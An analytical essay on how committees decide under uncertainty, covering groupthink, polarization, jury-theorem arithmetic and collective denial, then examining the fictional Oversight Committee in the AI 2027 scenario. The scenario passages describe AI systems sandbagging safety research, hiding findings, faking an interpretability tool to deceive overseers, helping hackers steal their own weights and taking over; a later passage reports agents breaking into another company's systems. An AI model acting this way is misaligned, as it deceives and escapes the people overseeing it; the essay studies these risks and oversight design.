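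Baron's argument would explain some puzzling laboratory results. If most groups already show the symptoms, adding cohesion or a threat will not change much, and the comparison groups will do badly too, as Turner's did. It would also fit the Bay of Pigs, where a new group deferred to experts. But because the theory predicts groupthink nearly everywhere, it does little to explain why some groups avoid it. His third condition is the most useful here, because a committee can test whether confident members speak up more than unsure ones.

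Polarization also appears in decisions with real stakes. David Schkade and Cass Sunstein found that on American federal appeals courts, where judges usually sit in threes, Republican appointees vote more conservatively when sitting with two other Republican appointees than with at least one Democratic appointee. Democratic appointees likewise vote more liberally when sitting with two other Democratic appointees. Schkade and colleagues (2007) also assembled groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs to discuss climate change and other issues. The Boulder groups generally moved left and the Colorado Springs groups moved right, while disagreement within each group shrank.

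In a more recent study, Jessica Keating and her colleagues had small groups of like-minded people discuss whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush was the better president. Participants underestimated how far the discussion had polarized them because they misremembered what they had thought before. A committee would therefore need written ratings from before the meeting to measure such a shift, since members would not accurately remember their earlier views.

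The best field evidence that discussion can reduce polarization comes from *America in One Room*, a 2019 event that brought together about 500 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend. James Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that Democrats and Republicans moved closer on many of the issues that had divided them most. The event included people from both parties, balanced briefing materials and trained moderators. An administration's crisis committee usually lacks all three, and its members could not spend a weekend on each question.

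### What a majority is worth

The jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, concerns how likely a majority is to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem and its descendants form the technical core of arguments that democracies make good decisions. In the original version, an odd number of members vote independently on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and each is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) presents the proof that the majority becomes more reliable as members join and that its accuracy approaches certainty. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, no other way of using the votes does better than majority rule.

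Suppose ten members are each right 60 per cent of the time. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(10, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways of picking *k* people from ten. Adding up the cases gives a correct majority about 63 per cent of the time, a tie 20 per cent and a wrong majority 17 per cent. If a coin decides ties, the committee is right 73 per cent of the time, and 101 such members would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, the results flip, and the majority of ten is wrong 63 per cent of the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that when nothing is known about the voters' competence, the conditions for the theorem are very unlikely to hold, unless better-informed voters get more weight. Nobody on a crisis committee has a record of past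 judgements on nuclear war from which to estimate *p*.

After a vote, the margin also matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right as

1 / (1 + (*q*/*p*)^*d*)

where *q* is 1 − *p* and *d* is the difference between the two sides. With *p* at 60 per cent, a 6–4 majority has a 69 per cent chance of being right, and a 9–1 majority has a 96 per cent chance. Only the difference matters, so a vote of 51–49 is worth exactly as much as 6–4.

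Group A moved from 6–4 to 9–1 through discussion. An outsider who saw only the final vote and used this formula would put the probability that the project was safe at 96 per cent, compared with 69 per cent from the first vote, although the members might have learned nothing about the project. The formula applies only to independent votes, and members who have spent hours persuading each other do not vote independently. A secret ballot before the discussion is better evidence for this estimate.

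Discussion can still justify greater confidence. Suppose ten members each have an independent clue that alone would raise the probability of danger from 50 to 60 per cent. Pooling all ten clues would raise it to about 98 per cent, so the group would be right to come out much more alarmed than any member went in. If all ten had read the same briefing, the right answer would still be 60 per cent and any further alarm would be a mistake, although members would feel much the same after either meeting.

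### Correlated errors

If all ten members rely entirely on one source that is right 60 per cent of the time, the committee is also right 60 per cent of the time. It votes unanimously whether it is right or wrong, so it never ties, and it is wrong 40 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent if the members judged independently.

Most committees lie somewhere between full independence and complete reliance on one source. One way to model them is to treat each member's judgement as the sum of a part that everyone shares and a private part. In a very large committee the private parts cancel out and the shared part remains. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives the error that is left. Here ρ is the correlation between members' underlying judgements, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a score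 on a bell curve into a probability:

error of an unlimited committee = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

| Correlation between members | Error of one member | Error of an unlimited committee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 36% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which most committees would be glad to have, leaves a fifth of decisions wrong however many people join.

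Committees of AI systems face the same problem. The paper on AI advisers cites another 2026 study, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, about panels of language models that judge other models' work. By a common approximation, *n* equally correlated voters are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between voters, so nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44.

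*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews Serguei Kaniovski's finding that committees with the same correlations between each pair of members can still have very different chances of being right. It also describes Krishna Ladha's 1992 result that voters whose errors tend to run in opposite directions can outperform independent voters, even if some of them know little. A committee could try to get this effect by choosing members from agencies with opposing biases, such as one that usually overstates a threat and one that usually understates it.

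### How many votes it should take to stop

A committee deciding whether to stop a possibly dangerous activity can mistakenly let it continue when the danger is real, or stop it when there is none. Suppose again that its ten members vote independently and are each right 60 per cent of the time. Changing the number of votes needed to stop makes one mistake rarer and the other more common.

| Votes needed to stop | Carries on despite a real danger | Stops when there is no danger |
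|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 83% |
| 4 | 5% | 62% |
| 5 | 17% | 37% |
| 6 | 37% | 17% |
| 7 | 62% | 5% |
| 8 | 83% | 1% |

"Majority rule" is ambiguous here because it doesn't specify what happens in a tie. If stopping needs six votes, the committee misses a real danger 37 per cent of the time. If continuing needs six votes, five are enough to stop, and the committee misses the danger only 17 per cent of the time, with the same members holding the same opinions. Members who want to stop therefore have a large advantage when the majority is required for continuing.

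The best threshold depends on how common the danger is and how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose that the danger is real one time in 100 and that missing it is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. A six-vote threshold then has an expected loss of 3.8 needless stops per decision, under the rule applied earlier to the missile crisis. The best threshold, three votes, reduces the loss to 0.95, but always stopping without a vote gives a loss of only 0.99. Voting helps so little because members who are right 60 per cent of the time are too unreliable to provide much reassurance about a disaster that bad.

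Members may also vote differently when the number of votes required changes. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that strategic jurors may convict innocent people more often under a unanimity rule than under majority rule. When conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if everyone else has voted guilty, and a juror who realizes this may set aside private doubts. A committee member who could veto a project might likewise reason that if nine colleagues are calm, the worry is probably mistaken.

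None of these thresholds helps when all ten members rely on one source. They then all vote the same way, so the committee misses 40 per cent of real dangers whether it requires one vote or ten.

The paper on committees of AI agents shows that unanimity can even be a bad sign when members' errors are more closely correlated in the bad case than in the good one. Suppose each member independently approves a sound project 80 per cent of the time. If the project is flawed, a misleading report convinces everyone half the time, and otherwise each member independently approves it 20 per cent of the time. One member's approval is still mild evidence that the project is sound, since a member approves a flawed project 60 per cent of the time overall. But all members of a ten-person committee approve a sound project 11 per cent of the time and a flawed one 50 per cent of the time. Someone who began with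 even odds should conclude from a 10–0 vote that the project is probably flawed.

Kennedy could have used this idea in April 1961, when his advisers' confidence came mainly from the CIA's planners. It is even more relevant when the source may be deceiving the committee, because a deceiver would try to convince everyone.

### When denial spreads

The models so far assume that members want to know the truth. In *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) instead assumes that people find hope pleasant and dread painful. He shows that sensible people may then all ignore bad news that each of them has received, even without pressure to conform and without learning from each other's behaviour.

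In his model, several people work on a joint project, and each chooses whether to carry on or hold back. Carrying on costs *c*. Each member later receives

θ × (α × own choice + (1 − α) × average choice of the others)

where a choice counts as 1 for carrying on and 0 for holding back, and θ is the value of the project. It is high (θ_H) with probability *q* and low (θ_L) otherwise. The number 1 − α measures how much each member's fate depends on the others. Everyone sees the same signal about θ. After bad news, a member can accept it or, perhaps at some mental cost, put it out of mind and go on believing in the project. People who know that they tend to do this discount their own optimism accordingly. While they wait for the outcome, members enjoy or dread what they expect, and the number *s* says how strongly.

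Suppose that θ is 10 if the project is good and −10 if it is bad, and that it is good 90 per cent of the time. A fifth of each member's payoff depends on that member's own choice and four fifths on the others'. Carrying on costs 1, denial has no mental cost, there is no discounting of the future, and *s* is 0.25. After bad news, one member's payoffs are:

| | The others accept the news | The others deny it |
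|---|---|---|
| This member accepts it | 0 | −10 |
| This member denies it | −0.5 | −9 |

If everyone accepts the news, they all hold back and lose nothing. A lone denier would gain 2.5 units from hope but lose 2 from the failing project and 1 from carrying on, ending at −0.5, so denial is the worse choice. If the others are in denial, they carry on, and this member loses 8 units whatever he or she believes. A realist loses another 2 from dreading this during the waiting period, ending at −10. A denier also carries on and loses 11 in all, but gains 2 from hope in the meantime, ending at −9. Denial is then the better choice for each member, and the whole group ends up at −9 instead of 0.

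Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle. If the others' denial makes a member's prospects worse, the truth becomes more painful and the temptation to deny it grows. If their optimism helps, as it would on a project that is worth pursuing even in bad times, the effect reverses and the others' denial makes it easier to face the facts. He uses this to separate harmful groupthink from useful morale. Both realism and denial can sustain themselves when

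(1 − *q*)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

and *s* falls within a certain range. In the example the two sides are 2 and 8, and the range of *s* is from about 0.19 to 0.30. The same people with the same information could therefore settle into either pattern.

The condition is easiest to meet when the disaster is rare, the loss is great and nobody can escape the consequences. Bénabou therefore expects collective denial most in ventures with new and complex technology, which are usually profitable but have a small chance of disaster. A nuclear confrontation also fits, since the advisers shared the country's fate.

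Making the disaster worse has mixed effects. It increases the harm a lone denier would suffer, which helps a realistic group stay realistic. But if the members' fates are closely tied, worse news can also frighten a realistic group into denial. In the example, this requires the mental cost of denial to be above about 1.6 units, which is more than the cost of carrying on, so it looks like a special case.

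The model also offers a different reading of cohesion, a factor on which laboratory results were contradictory. Bénabou's members need not like each other, but they must depend on each other's choices and have few ways out. He also shows that in a hierarchy, subordinates tend to take their beliefs from the leader, because the leader's mistakes affect them more than theirs affect the leader. That could produce the effects of directive leadership without the leader putting pressure on anyone. Because members may want to silence whoever brings bad news once it arrives, he argues that organisations do better if they commit in advance to protecting dissent.

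There is good evidence for parts of the idea that one group member's denial can cause another's. People who get bad news about their own IQ adjust their beliefs less than a careful reasoner would, and some pay to avoid learning their exact score. Managers who worked on mortgage-backed securities were more likely than outsiders to buy homes at the peak of the American housing bubble, which suggests they believed in what they were selling. But these findings concern individuals or whole industries, and do not show denial spreading from one member to another.

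The model also fits a workforce better than a crisis committee. Each person in it makes a separate choice and cannot stop the others, so accepting the truth brings only dread. On a committee split 5–5, one member who accepts the truth can stop the project, which is a practical reason for realism that the model leaves out. Members who expect to be outvoted 9–1 lack this reason, as do staff who believe that the leader has already decided.

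## The Oversight Committee in the AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-writers published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They worked forward from the present by repeatedly asking what would happen next, so the scenario's fictional Oversight Committee is an informed guess about how such a group would behave. The committee splits 6–4 in each of the story's two endings, over evidence that could be a false alarm. When a committee is this closely split, each member has a practical reason to face bad news, since one or two votes may decide the outcome.

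### The evidence against Agent-4

In the scenario, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed by September 2027. Agent-4 learned in training to score well on difficult tasks. Its trainers also tried to teach it honesty, but they could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases, and elsewhere they rewarded answers that merely looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 pursues success at its tasks and treats the company's rules as a nuisance. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

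The staff can't see any of this directly. The first clue comes from Agent-3, the previous model, which monitors Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some tasks in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals. Noise should make the results worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was doing the work badly on purpose. Probes that read the model's internal activity indicate that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Researchers have also deliberately built misaligned models to study, and found that OpenBrain's methods would neither fix misalignment nor reliably detect it.

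All of this could have an innocent explanation. The probes give false alarms, and AI systems often respond to small changes for no known reason. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain could miss a dangerous system, not that it has one. Sceptics in the company add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 watches it, but Agent-3 is much less capable than Agent-4. AI 2027 also calculates that if OpenBrain used 1 per cent of its computing power for monitoring, with a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, it could check only a tenth of Agent-4's computation.

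Inconclusive evidence can still change a careful reader's estimate substantially. For example, someone might start with a 10 per cent probability that Agent-4 is misaligned, and think the noise result and the probe readings are each three times as likely if it is. Either clue alone would raise the probability to 25 per cent, and both together would raise it to 50 per cent. If the clues share a cause, such as a fault in the company's testing methods, the second adds little and the probability stays closer to 25 per cent.

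The researchers circulate a memo about their concerns. In tense meetings, the safety team asks the company to stop Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent system. The executives are interested, but they consider the evidence circumstantial and worry that a pause would let China take the lead.

### The leak and the debate

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China joins in. White House officials, already nervous about misalignment, job losses and the power OpenBrain has acquired, amend an existing contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit alongside company leaders. The officials consider replacing OpenBrain's CEO but drop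 the idea after the staff protest.

The worried researchers tell the committee that the project is moving too fast and depends on a system that may be misaligned. They say that if the company keeps trusting Agent-4, there is a serious chance that AI systems will take over. Less worried researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead over DeepCent unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that would give Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring and keep OpenBrain moving at almost full speed.

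Inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned can still justify slowing down, because the committee has to compare two dangers rather than establish guilt as a criminal court would. Suppose that continuing with a misaligned Agent-4 has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a takeover. Slowing down avoids this, but raises the chance that China wins the race by 20 percentage points. A member who thinks a Chinese victory is half as bad as a takeover should vote to slow down once the probability of misalignment is above 12.5 per cent. For a member who thinks they are equally bad, the threshold is 25 per cent. Both thresholds are far short of proof, so much of the disagreement should be about how bad losing the lead would be.

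The executives probably overstated this drawback. In August, White House officials had drawn up a plan to protect America's lead. The government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry, to take the datacentres of other American AI companies and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power would rise from 20 to 50 per cent, against DeepCent's 10. Nobody mentions this plan in the committee's debate. China had also been sounding out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success, which makes a last-minute treaty seem less far-fetched than the executives suggested. AI 2027 summarises the debate in a few sentences and may have left these points out. But if the officials knew about the plan and the executives didn't, the committee faced something like a hidden profile.

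### Two votes of 6–4

In the racing ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. AI 2027 doesn't say what decided the vote. Afterwards OpenBrain changes its written rules for the model and lightly retrains it with a new technique, and the warning signs disappear. The company's leaders are easily convinced that they have dealt with the risk. Agent-4 becomes more cautious to avoid confirming people's concerns, and it designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests.

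By November, Agent-5 controls what the committee sees. It withholds anything that would make the members stop and produces polished evidence that encourages them to trust it. For example, it builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The committee grants it more autonomy. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses. In mid-2030, AI systems kill almost everyone.

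In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, because of immense public pressure and its members' own fears of misalignment. OpenBrain first leaves Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory through which its copies communicate, so they have to send each other messages in English that weaker models can read. The company then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The copies contradict each other, and the researchers discover that Agent-4 was hiding what it had learned about how AI systems work so that it could control its successor. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, which accelerates research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, but reasons in English that people can follow.

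The leak, the public anger and the arguments are the same in both endings, and only two members need to vote differently to separate them. AI 2027 does not treat the two votes as equally likely. The racing ending was written first, as the one judged most plausible, and the other was added to show a more hopeful outcome.

The committee doesn't stay cautious for long after the slowdown vote. OpenBrain loses its lead by December and regains it only because the President uses the Defense Production Act. In February 2028, after consulting the committee, he decides to race China for outright victory. In April some researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, a superintelligent system, because AI systems wrote most of the tests and arguments for its safety. They don't get the extra time. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, so people survive, but a committee that approved such a gamble hardly deserves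 a high rating for process quality.

### The committee compared with ExComm

| | ExComm, October 1962 | Oversight Committee, October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Advised a president, who decided | Decides by majority vote |
| Time | Six days before Kennedy announced the blockade | Leak, creation and vote all within a month |
| Options | Air strikes, invasion, blockade, a trade of missiles | Stop Agent-4, continue, or continue with extra safety work |
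| Reversibility | Kennedy could lift a blockade but not undo an air strike | OpenBrain could restart Agent-4 but not undo a takeover |
| Outside pressure | Little at first, because the crisis was secret | Intense before the committee even meets |
| Information | Spy-plane photographs and CIA analysts | Company researchers and AI monitors |

Kennedy could ignore a majority of ExComm, as he did on 27 October 1962. A doubter on the Oversight Committee has to win over colleagues, some of whom run the company that would lose by stopping. But the President keeps a good deal of power in the scenario. In the racing ending, the President rather than the committee rejects the Chinese offer.

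The Oversight Committee and ExComm have similar amounts of time, but they can't use it in the same way. Kennedy's six days let his advisers work through the blockade before he announced it. Each copy of Agent-4 runs at 50 times human speed, so six days for the committee are equivalent to 300 days for the copy. A long discussion would give the suspect system most of a year to prepare, unless the company restricted it first. Stopping Agent-4 until the safety team had finished further tests, as the team originally requested, would have avoided this problem.

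Locking the shared memory is much closer to Kennedy's blockade than the CEO's compromise is. The lock was limited, OpenBrain could have reversed it within hours, and it gave the researchers new evidence. The compromise does resemble the blockade in falling between two more drastic options. But the blockade put pressure on the adversary and left the other options open, while the compromise lets the dangerous activity continue and hides its warning signs.

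Outside pressure also affects the two committees differently. Kennedy kept the crisis secret for its first six days, which spared him public demands for an attack while his advisers argued. Secrecy would probably have hurt the Oversight Committee, which exists only because of the leak. In the slowdown ending, public pressure pushes its members towards caution. But the public could as easily have feared China more than it feared Agent-4, so a committee can't rely on public pressure to make it careful.

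### An adversary inside the company

The most important difference from ExComm is that the committee's adversary works inside the company it oversees. Soviet officials did not interpret ExComm's photographs or guard the White House, but Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research. Its copies also protect the company's network by watching for suspicious traffic and searching for weaknesses that a hacker could exploit. The committee therefore has to rely on Agent-4's work for much of what it can learn about whether anyone has tampered with the records.

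Kennedy could impose the blockade without losing his own staff, but OpenBrain would lose most of its research capacity if it stopped Agent-4. So judging whether the system is safe gets mixed up with judging whether the company can manage without it. Acting on any suspicion becomes harder the longer the company relies on Agent-4.

In this respect the Bay of Pigs is a better comparison than the missile crisis, because Kennedy's advisers relied on the CIA officials who wanted to carry out the plan. But those advisers could have looked at a map, while the Oversight Committee has few checks that simple, and Agent-5's fake tool would pass most of them.

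By November, the committee is reassured that nothing bad has happened since its vote. But a misaligned system waiting for a safe moment would behave as well in the meantime as an aligned one, so a month without incident is almost no evidence either way. Questioning isolated copies of the system separately is useful because a dishonest system would respond differently from an honest one.

### Which details fit the research

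The patched-over warnings are among the most believable parts of the story. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) warns project leaders against hastily patching bad behaviour, citing research in which such attempts made a model better at deceiving people or at exploiting the way its trainers scored it. The committee also fails to return to the question once the warning signs have gone, which matches a defect on Janis's list, not reconsidering a preferred option when new risks emerge.

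The CEO's false neutrality is also plausible, though researchers have tested it less directly. In laboratory studies, groups usually raise fewer facts or options when their leader pushes a preference. The CEO would appear to follow Janis's advice that a leader should state no preference, but would still steer the discussion by offering the option that undecided members will find easiest to accept. Kennedy did something similar on 19 October 1962, when he had tentatively chosen the blockade and told two aides to bring the group together. None of the experiments in Esser's review used a leader who hid a preference.

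The votes don't fit groupthink well. Four members openly oppose the majority, the committee has heard the strongest critics in person, and the press has published their memo. The members come from organisations with different interests, and the committee is new and half made up of wary officials, so it isn't obviously close-knit. A simpler explanation is that the executives wanted to keep going and some of the officials feared China more than Agent-4.

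Groupthink describes the committee better after the vote to keep racing than before it. By November the committee is "jubilant", and anyone who suspects Agent-5 of trickery sounds like a conspiracy theorist. Group polarization could explain part of this change, since discussion can turn a narrow majority into a large one. But AI 2027 doesn't say what became of the four members who voted to stop. They had good reason to ask for an independent test of Agent-5, and real groups with a persistent minority usually examine the facts more thoroughly. Agent-5's evidence may have persuaded them, or they may have thought they were certain to lose again.

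Readers also know before the debate starts that Agent-4 is misaligned, while the committee members do not, and this knowledge makes the majority in the racing ending look foolish. If Agent-4 had been aligned, readers might have admired the same six people for keeping their nerve. According to AI 2027, it is very plausible that a system like Agent-4 would never get caught, in which case there would be no memo and no vote.

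### Outside researchers as a cure for groupthink

AI 2027 makes one explicit claim about groupthink, which is that OpenBrain quintupled its expertise and decreased groupthink when it brought in the outside researchers. According to a later note, many schools of thought were now represented. Bringing in these researchers is very close to Janis's recommendation that a group invite outside experts to challenge it.

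The story doesn't really support the claim. The outsiders arrive after the vote to slow down, so they can't have improved that decision. They also join the alignment team, which had been right about Agent-4 from the beginning. OpenBrain had about ten experienced alignment researchers inside its secure project, but the people in charge didn't believe them. The outsiders mostly add people and knowledge, which lets the team question the frozen copies thoroughly and pursue dozens of research ideas at once. Those are good reasons to recruit them, whether or not the original team suffered from groupthink.

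Outsiders could have helped more if they had briefed the committee before it voted, though that would depend on who chose them. AI 2027 points out that alignment research has no settled standards, so for years it has been easy to find at least one expert willing to call almost anything safe. In the slowdown ending, hundreds of experts claim to have a quick solution for DeepCent, its leaders pick one that seems right to everyone present, and their next model is misaligned. A company that picks its own outside experts could make the same mistake while appearing to consult widely.

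### Committees in other scenarios

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published *AI 2027*, released another story, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* In it, two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's system, Elara-3, to test each other. Officials run isolated copies of both and give them complete records of each other's behaviour.

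Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has removed the most damaging evidence from its own records, and it points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House decides it can't keep running a system that is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The order comes too late because Agent-4 has already helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Veld's Oversight Committee appears in November, after the shutdown, and America's closest allies later get votes on a few of its most dangerous decisions.

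The President's standard of "more likely than not" is much stricter than the 12.5 to 25 per cent in the earlier example. It might still be right for someone who thinks a shutdown would be very harmful. In Veld's story, though, the week of testing matters less than the weeks before it, when nobody had restricted Agent-4.

Hastings-Woodhouse designs an oversight board of technical experts with binding authority over a single, government-run AI project. Before the project could use a new model internally or give it more access, its staff would have to present a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe for that use). A supermajority of the board would have to approve. She doesn't specify the threshold, but under a two-thirds rule, seven of ten members would have to agree, so a 6–4 vote to continue would fail.

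Her rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. A committee of ten fallible members using a rule like this rarely misses a real danger but often stops a safe project. She accepts that pauses are likely, because the project may be ready to train very advanced systems before anyone can write a convincing safety case for them.

She would also let any member of the technical staff briefly halt a training run, though longer pauses would need more senior approval. Someone who disagreed with the project's leaders on safety could ask for a ruling from a panel outside their chain of command, and stay anonymous by sending a representative. OpenBrain's safety team had nothing comparable, and its memo had a strong effect on the government's leaders only after somebody leaked it. She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse these powers.

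### AI systems as advisers to the committee

In both endings of *AI 2027*, officials come to depend on advice from AI systems. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's CEO consults a system called Safer-3 on most decisions, and the President asks it about geopolitics. Safer-3 prepares reports in advance on the hundred questions a user is most likely to ask.

An AI adviser like this could give a committee more options. Kennedy's advisers took days to develop the blockade. They also discussed Bohlen's proposal to approach Khrushchev privately, but dropped it before Kennedy announced the blockade. A good AI system could have set out both options in the first hour. It could also ask each member separately what he or she knew and combine the answers, which groups are bad at doing on their own. In *AI 2027* it might have uncovered the officials' plan for protecting the lead.

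Safer-3 offers the President three strategies: do nothing and lose to China, race, or make a deal. Holding the systems back for longer appears only under the first, which assumes defeat. Safer-3 presents the deal as a way to avoid war and gain time, but the President chooses to race. In Beijing, DeepCent's system is making similar arguments to China's leaders. Having more options doesn't make a leader weigh them carefully, and the leaders of both countries may now be working from much the same list.

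If every committee member consults the same AI system, their errors become correlated. This is tolerable on most subjects if the system is usually right, but disastrous when the members are deciding whether to trust the system itself. A misaligned system could be right 99 per cent of the time about everything else and still mislead them every time they asked about its own safety. If all the members deferred to it, they would miss the danger no matter how many of them there were.

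One precaution is to use a different system to judge the suspect one, but Veld's story suggests that this helps less if the suspect system has had access to the evidence. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses older, weaker models that the researchers trust more, and compensates for their weakness by forcing Agent-4's copies to communicate in plain English. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that the official responsible for carrying out an emergency halt have no contact with the model while on duty, so that it can't talk the official out of the halt. A committee could similarly keep some of its voting members from contact with the model.

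### What the writers recommend

An appendix to *AI 2027* is titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". Kokotajlo and his co-writers wrote that ending by starting from the vote and asking what would most likely leave humans in control. They don't endorse many of the choices in either ending, though they think slowing down was better than racing.

One reason for unease is that, in the slowdown ending, the committee grows to between ten and twenty executives and officials, including the President, who together control the world's most powerful AI systems. They debate whether to let both parties use these systems in the 2028 election, and enough of them vote to keep the election fair. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. ExComm never posed the second danger, because its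 members went back to their ordinary jobs.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own answer, *AI 2040*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to slow down together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look*, the agreement would let each side verify the other's compliance. Companies would disclose everything about their systems except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. Rodriguez and Cox add that the plan aims to keep the process reversible.

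These proposals address the causes of the Oversight Committee's problems. With a verified agreement, nobody could use a rival two months behind as an argument for continuing, and a committee would no longer depend on the company and its AI systems for all its information. The proposals also depend on two governments that distrust each other. According to the business site Timewell, the plan's less ambitious alternatives include sabotaging China's project and using some of America's lead to work on safety. The second is close to what the committee does in the slowdown ending. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also published tentative proposals for regulating American companies.

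### Objections to the scenario

Many critics think the scenario's events would take far longer. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, from January 2026, the risk expert Malcolm Murray says that AI would need many more practical skills and that the real world has "enormous inertia". In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, another critic says that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that have evolved over decades. The scenario's writers had called 2027 only their most likely date for fully autonomous coding, and some of them expected it later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander credits the scenario with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026, though as its co-writer he is not a neutral judge.

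Institutional inertia is a strong objection to the scenario's final chapters, in which AI systems take over armies and economies within a few years. It is a much weaker objection to the committee's vote, because a single company could come to depend on a suspect system long before governments had changed how they work. A slower pace would also give a committee more time.

A columnist at Faster, Please!, writing about *AI 2040*, argues that if a key premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, readers can treat all of it as absurd. The argument would apply to any long scenario. A story with ten independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, has only an 11 per cent chance of coming true. But the committee's dilemma needs only about three steps: a company relies on one system, ambiguous signs of misalignment appear, and a rival is close behind. If these are also independent and each 80 per cent likely,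 the chance of all three is 51 per cent, so readers can reject the scenario's ending and still take the dilemma seriously.

Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. The case for slowing down doesn't require that outcome to be inevitable. In the earlier example, a member should vote to slow down at a 12.5 or 25 per cent probability of misalignment, depending on how bad a Chinese victory would be. An accelerationist could reply that the probability is lower still, or that losing the race would be much worse than the example assumes, and the two sides actually disagree on these points.

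A reader who commented on the announcement of *AI 2040* thinks that a government convinced of the danger would take over the AI companies, since voters dislike them and it has the legal power to do so. If so, executives would have few votes on an oversight committee, and the committee would hear less about the cost to the company, but it would be no less exposed to the government's own fear of falling behind China.

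*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by another critic, supports the plan's call for openness, but its first objection is that the deal has no actual decision procedures. *AI 2027* has the same gap, since two members' votes decide whether humanity survives, without any explanation of who appointed them or what would have happened in a 5–5 vote. The day after publishing the plan, the AI Futures Project admitted that much work remained.

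## Exercises and real decisions about suspect AI systems

Scenario writers decide how every committee member votes, whereas participants in an exercise make their own choices in a crisis that the organisers have written. Since the summer of 2026 there have also been real decisions to stop work on powerful AI systems, after agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The evidence from exercises seems to conflict with these decisions. In one set of 43 games, no team held back its most advanced system because of an imminent safety concern, but in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had paused some of their training.

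### A simulated Principals Committee

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs the exercises that most resemble ExComm. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in the spring of 2025. In each run, between 11 and 14 people played the Principals Committee, the senior officials who prepare advice for the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. Only one group consisted entirely of officials.

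Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through systems around the world and taking over factories, for no known reason.

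All four groups wanted to shut down infected systems and disconnect vital infrastructure, but they doubted that the government could do it selectively or quickly. In the second turn, they also wanted to attack the agents, with ideas ranging from isolating one datacentre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Yet in every run, some players argued that the country would have to keep developing AI for its own defence.

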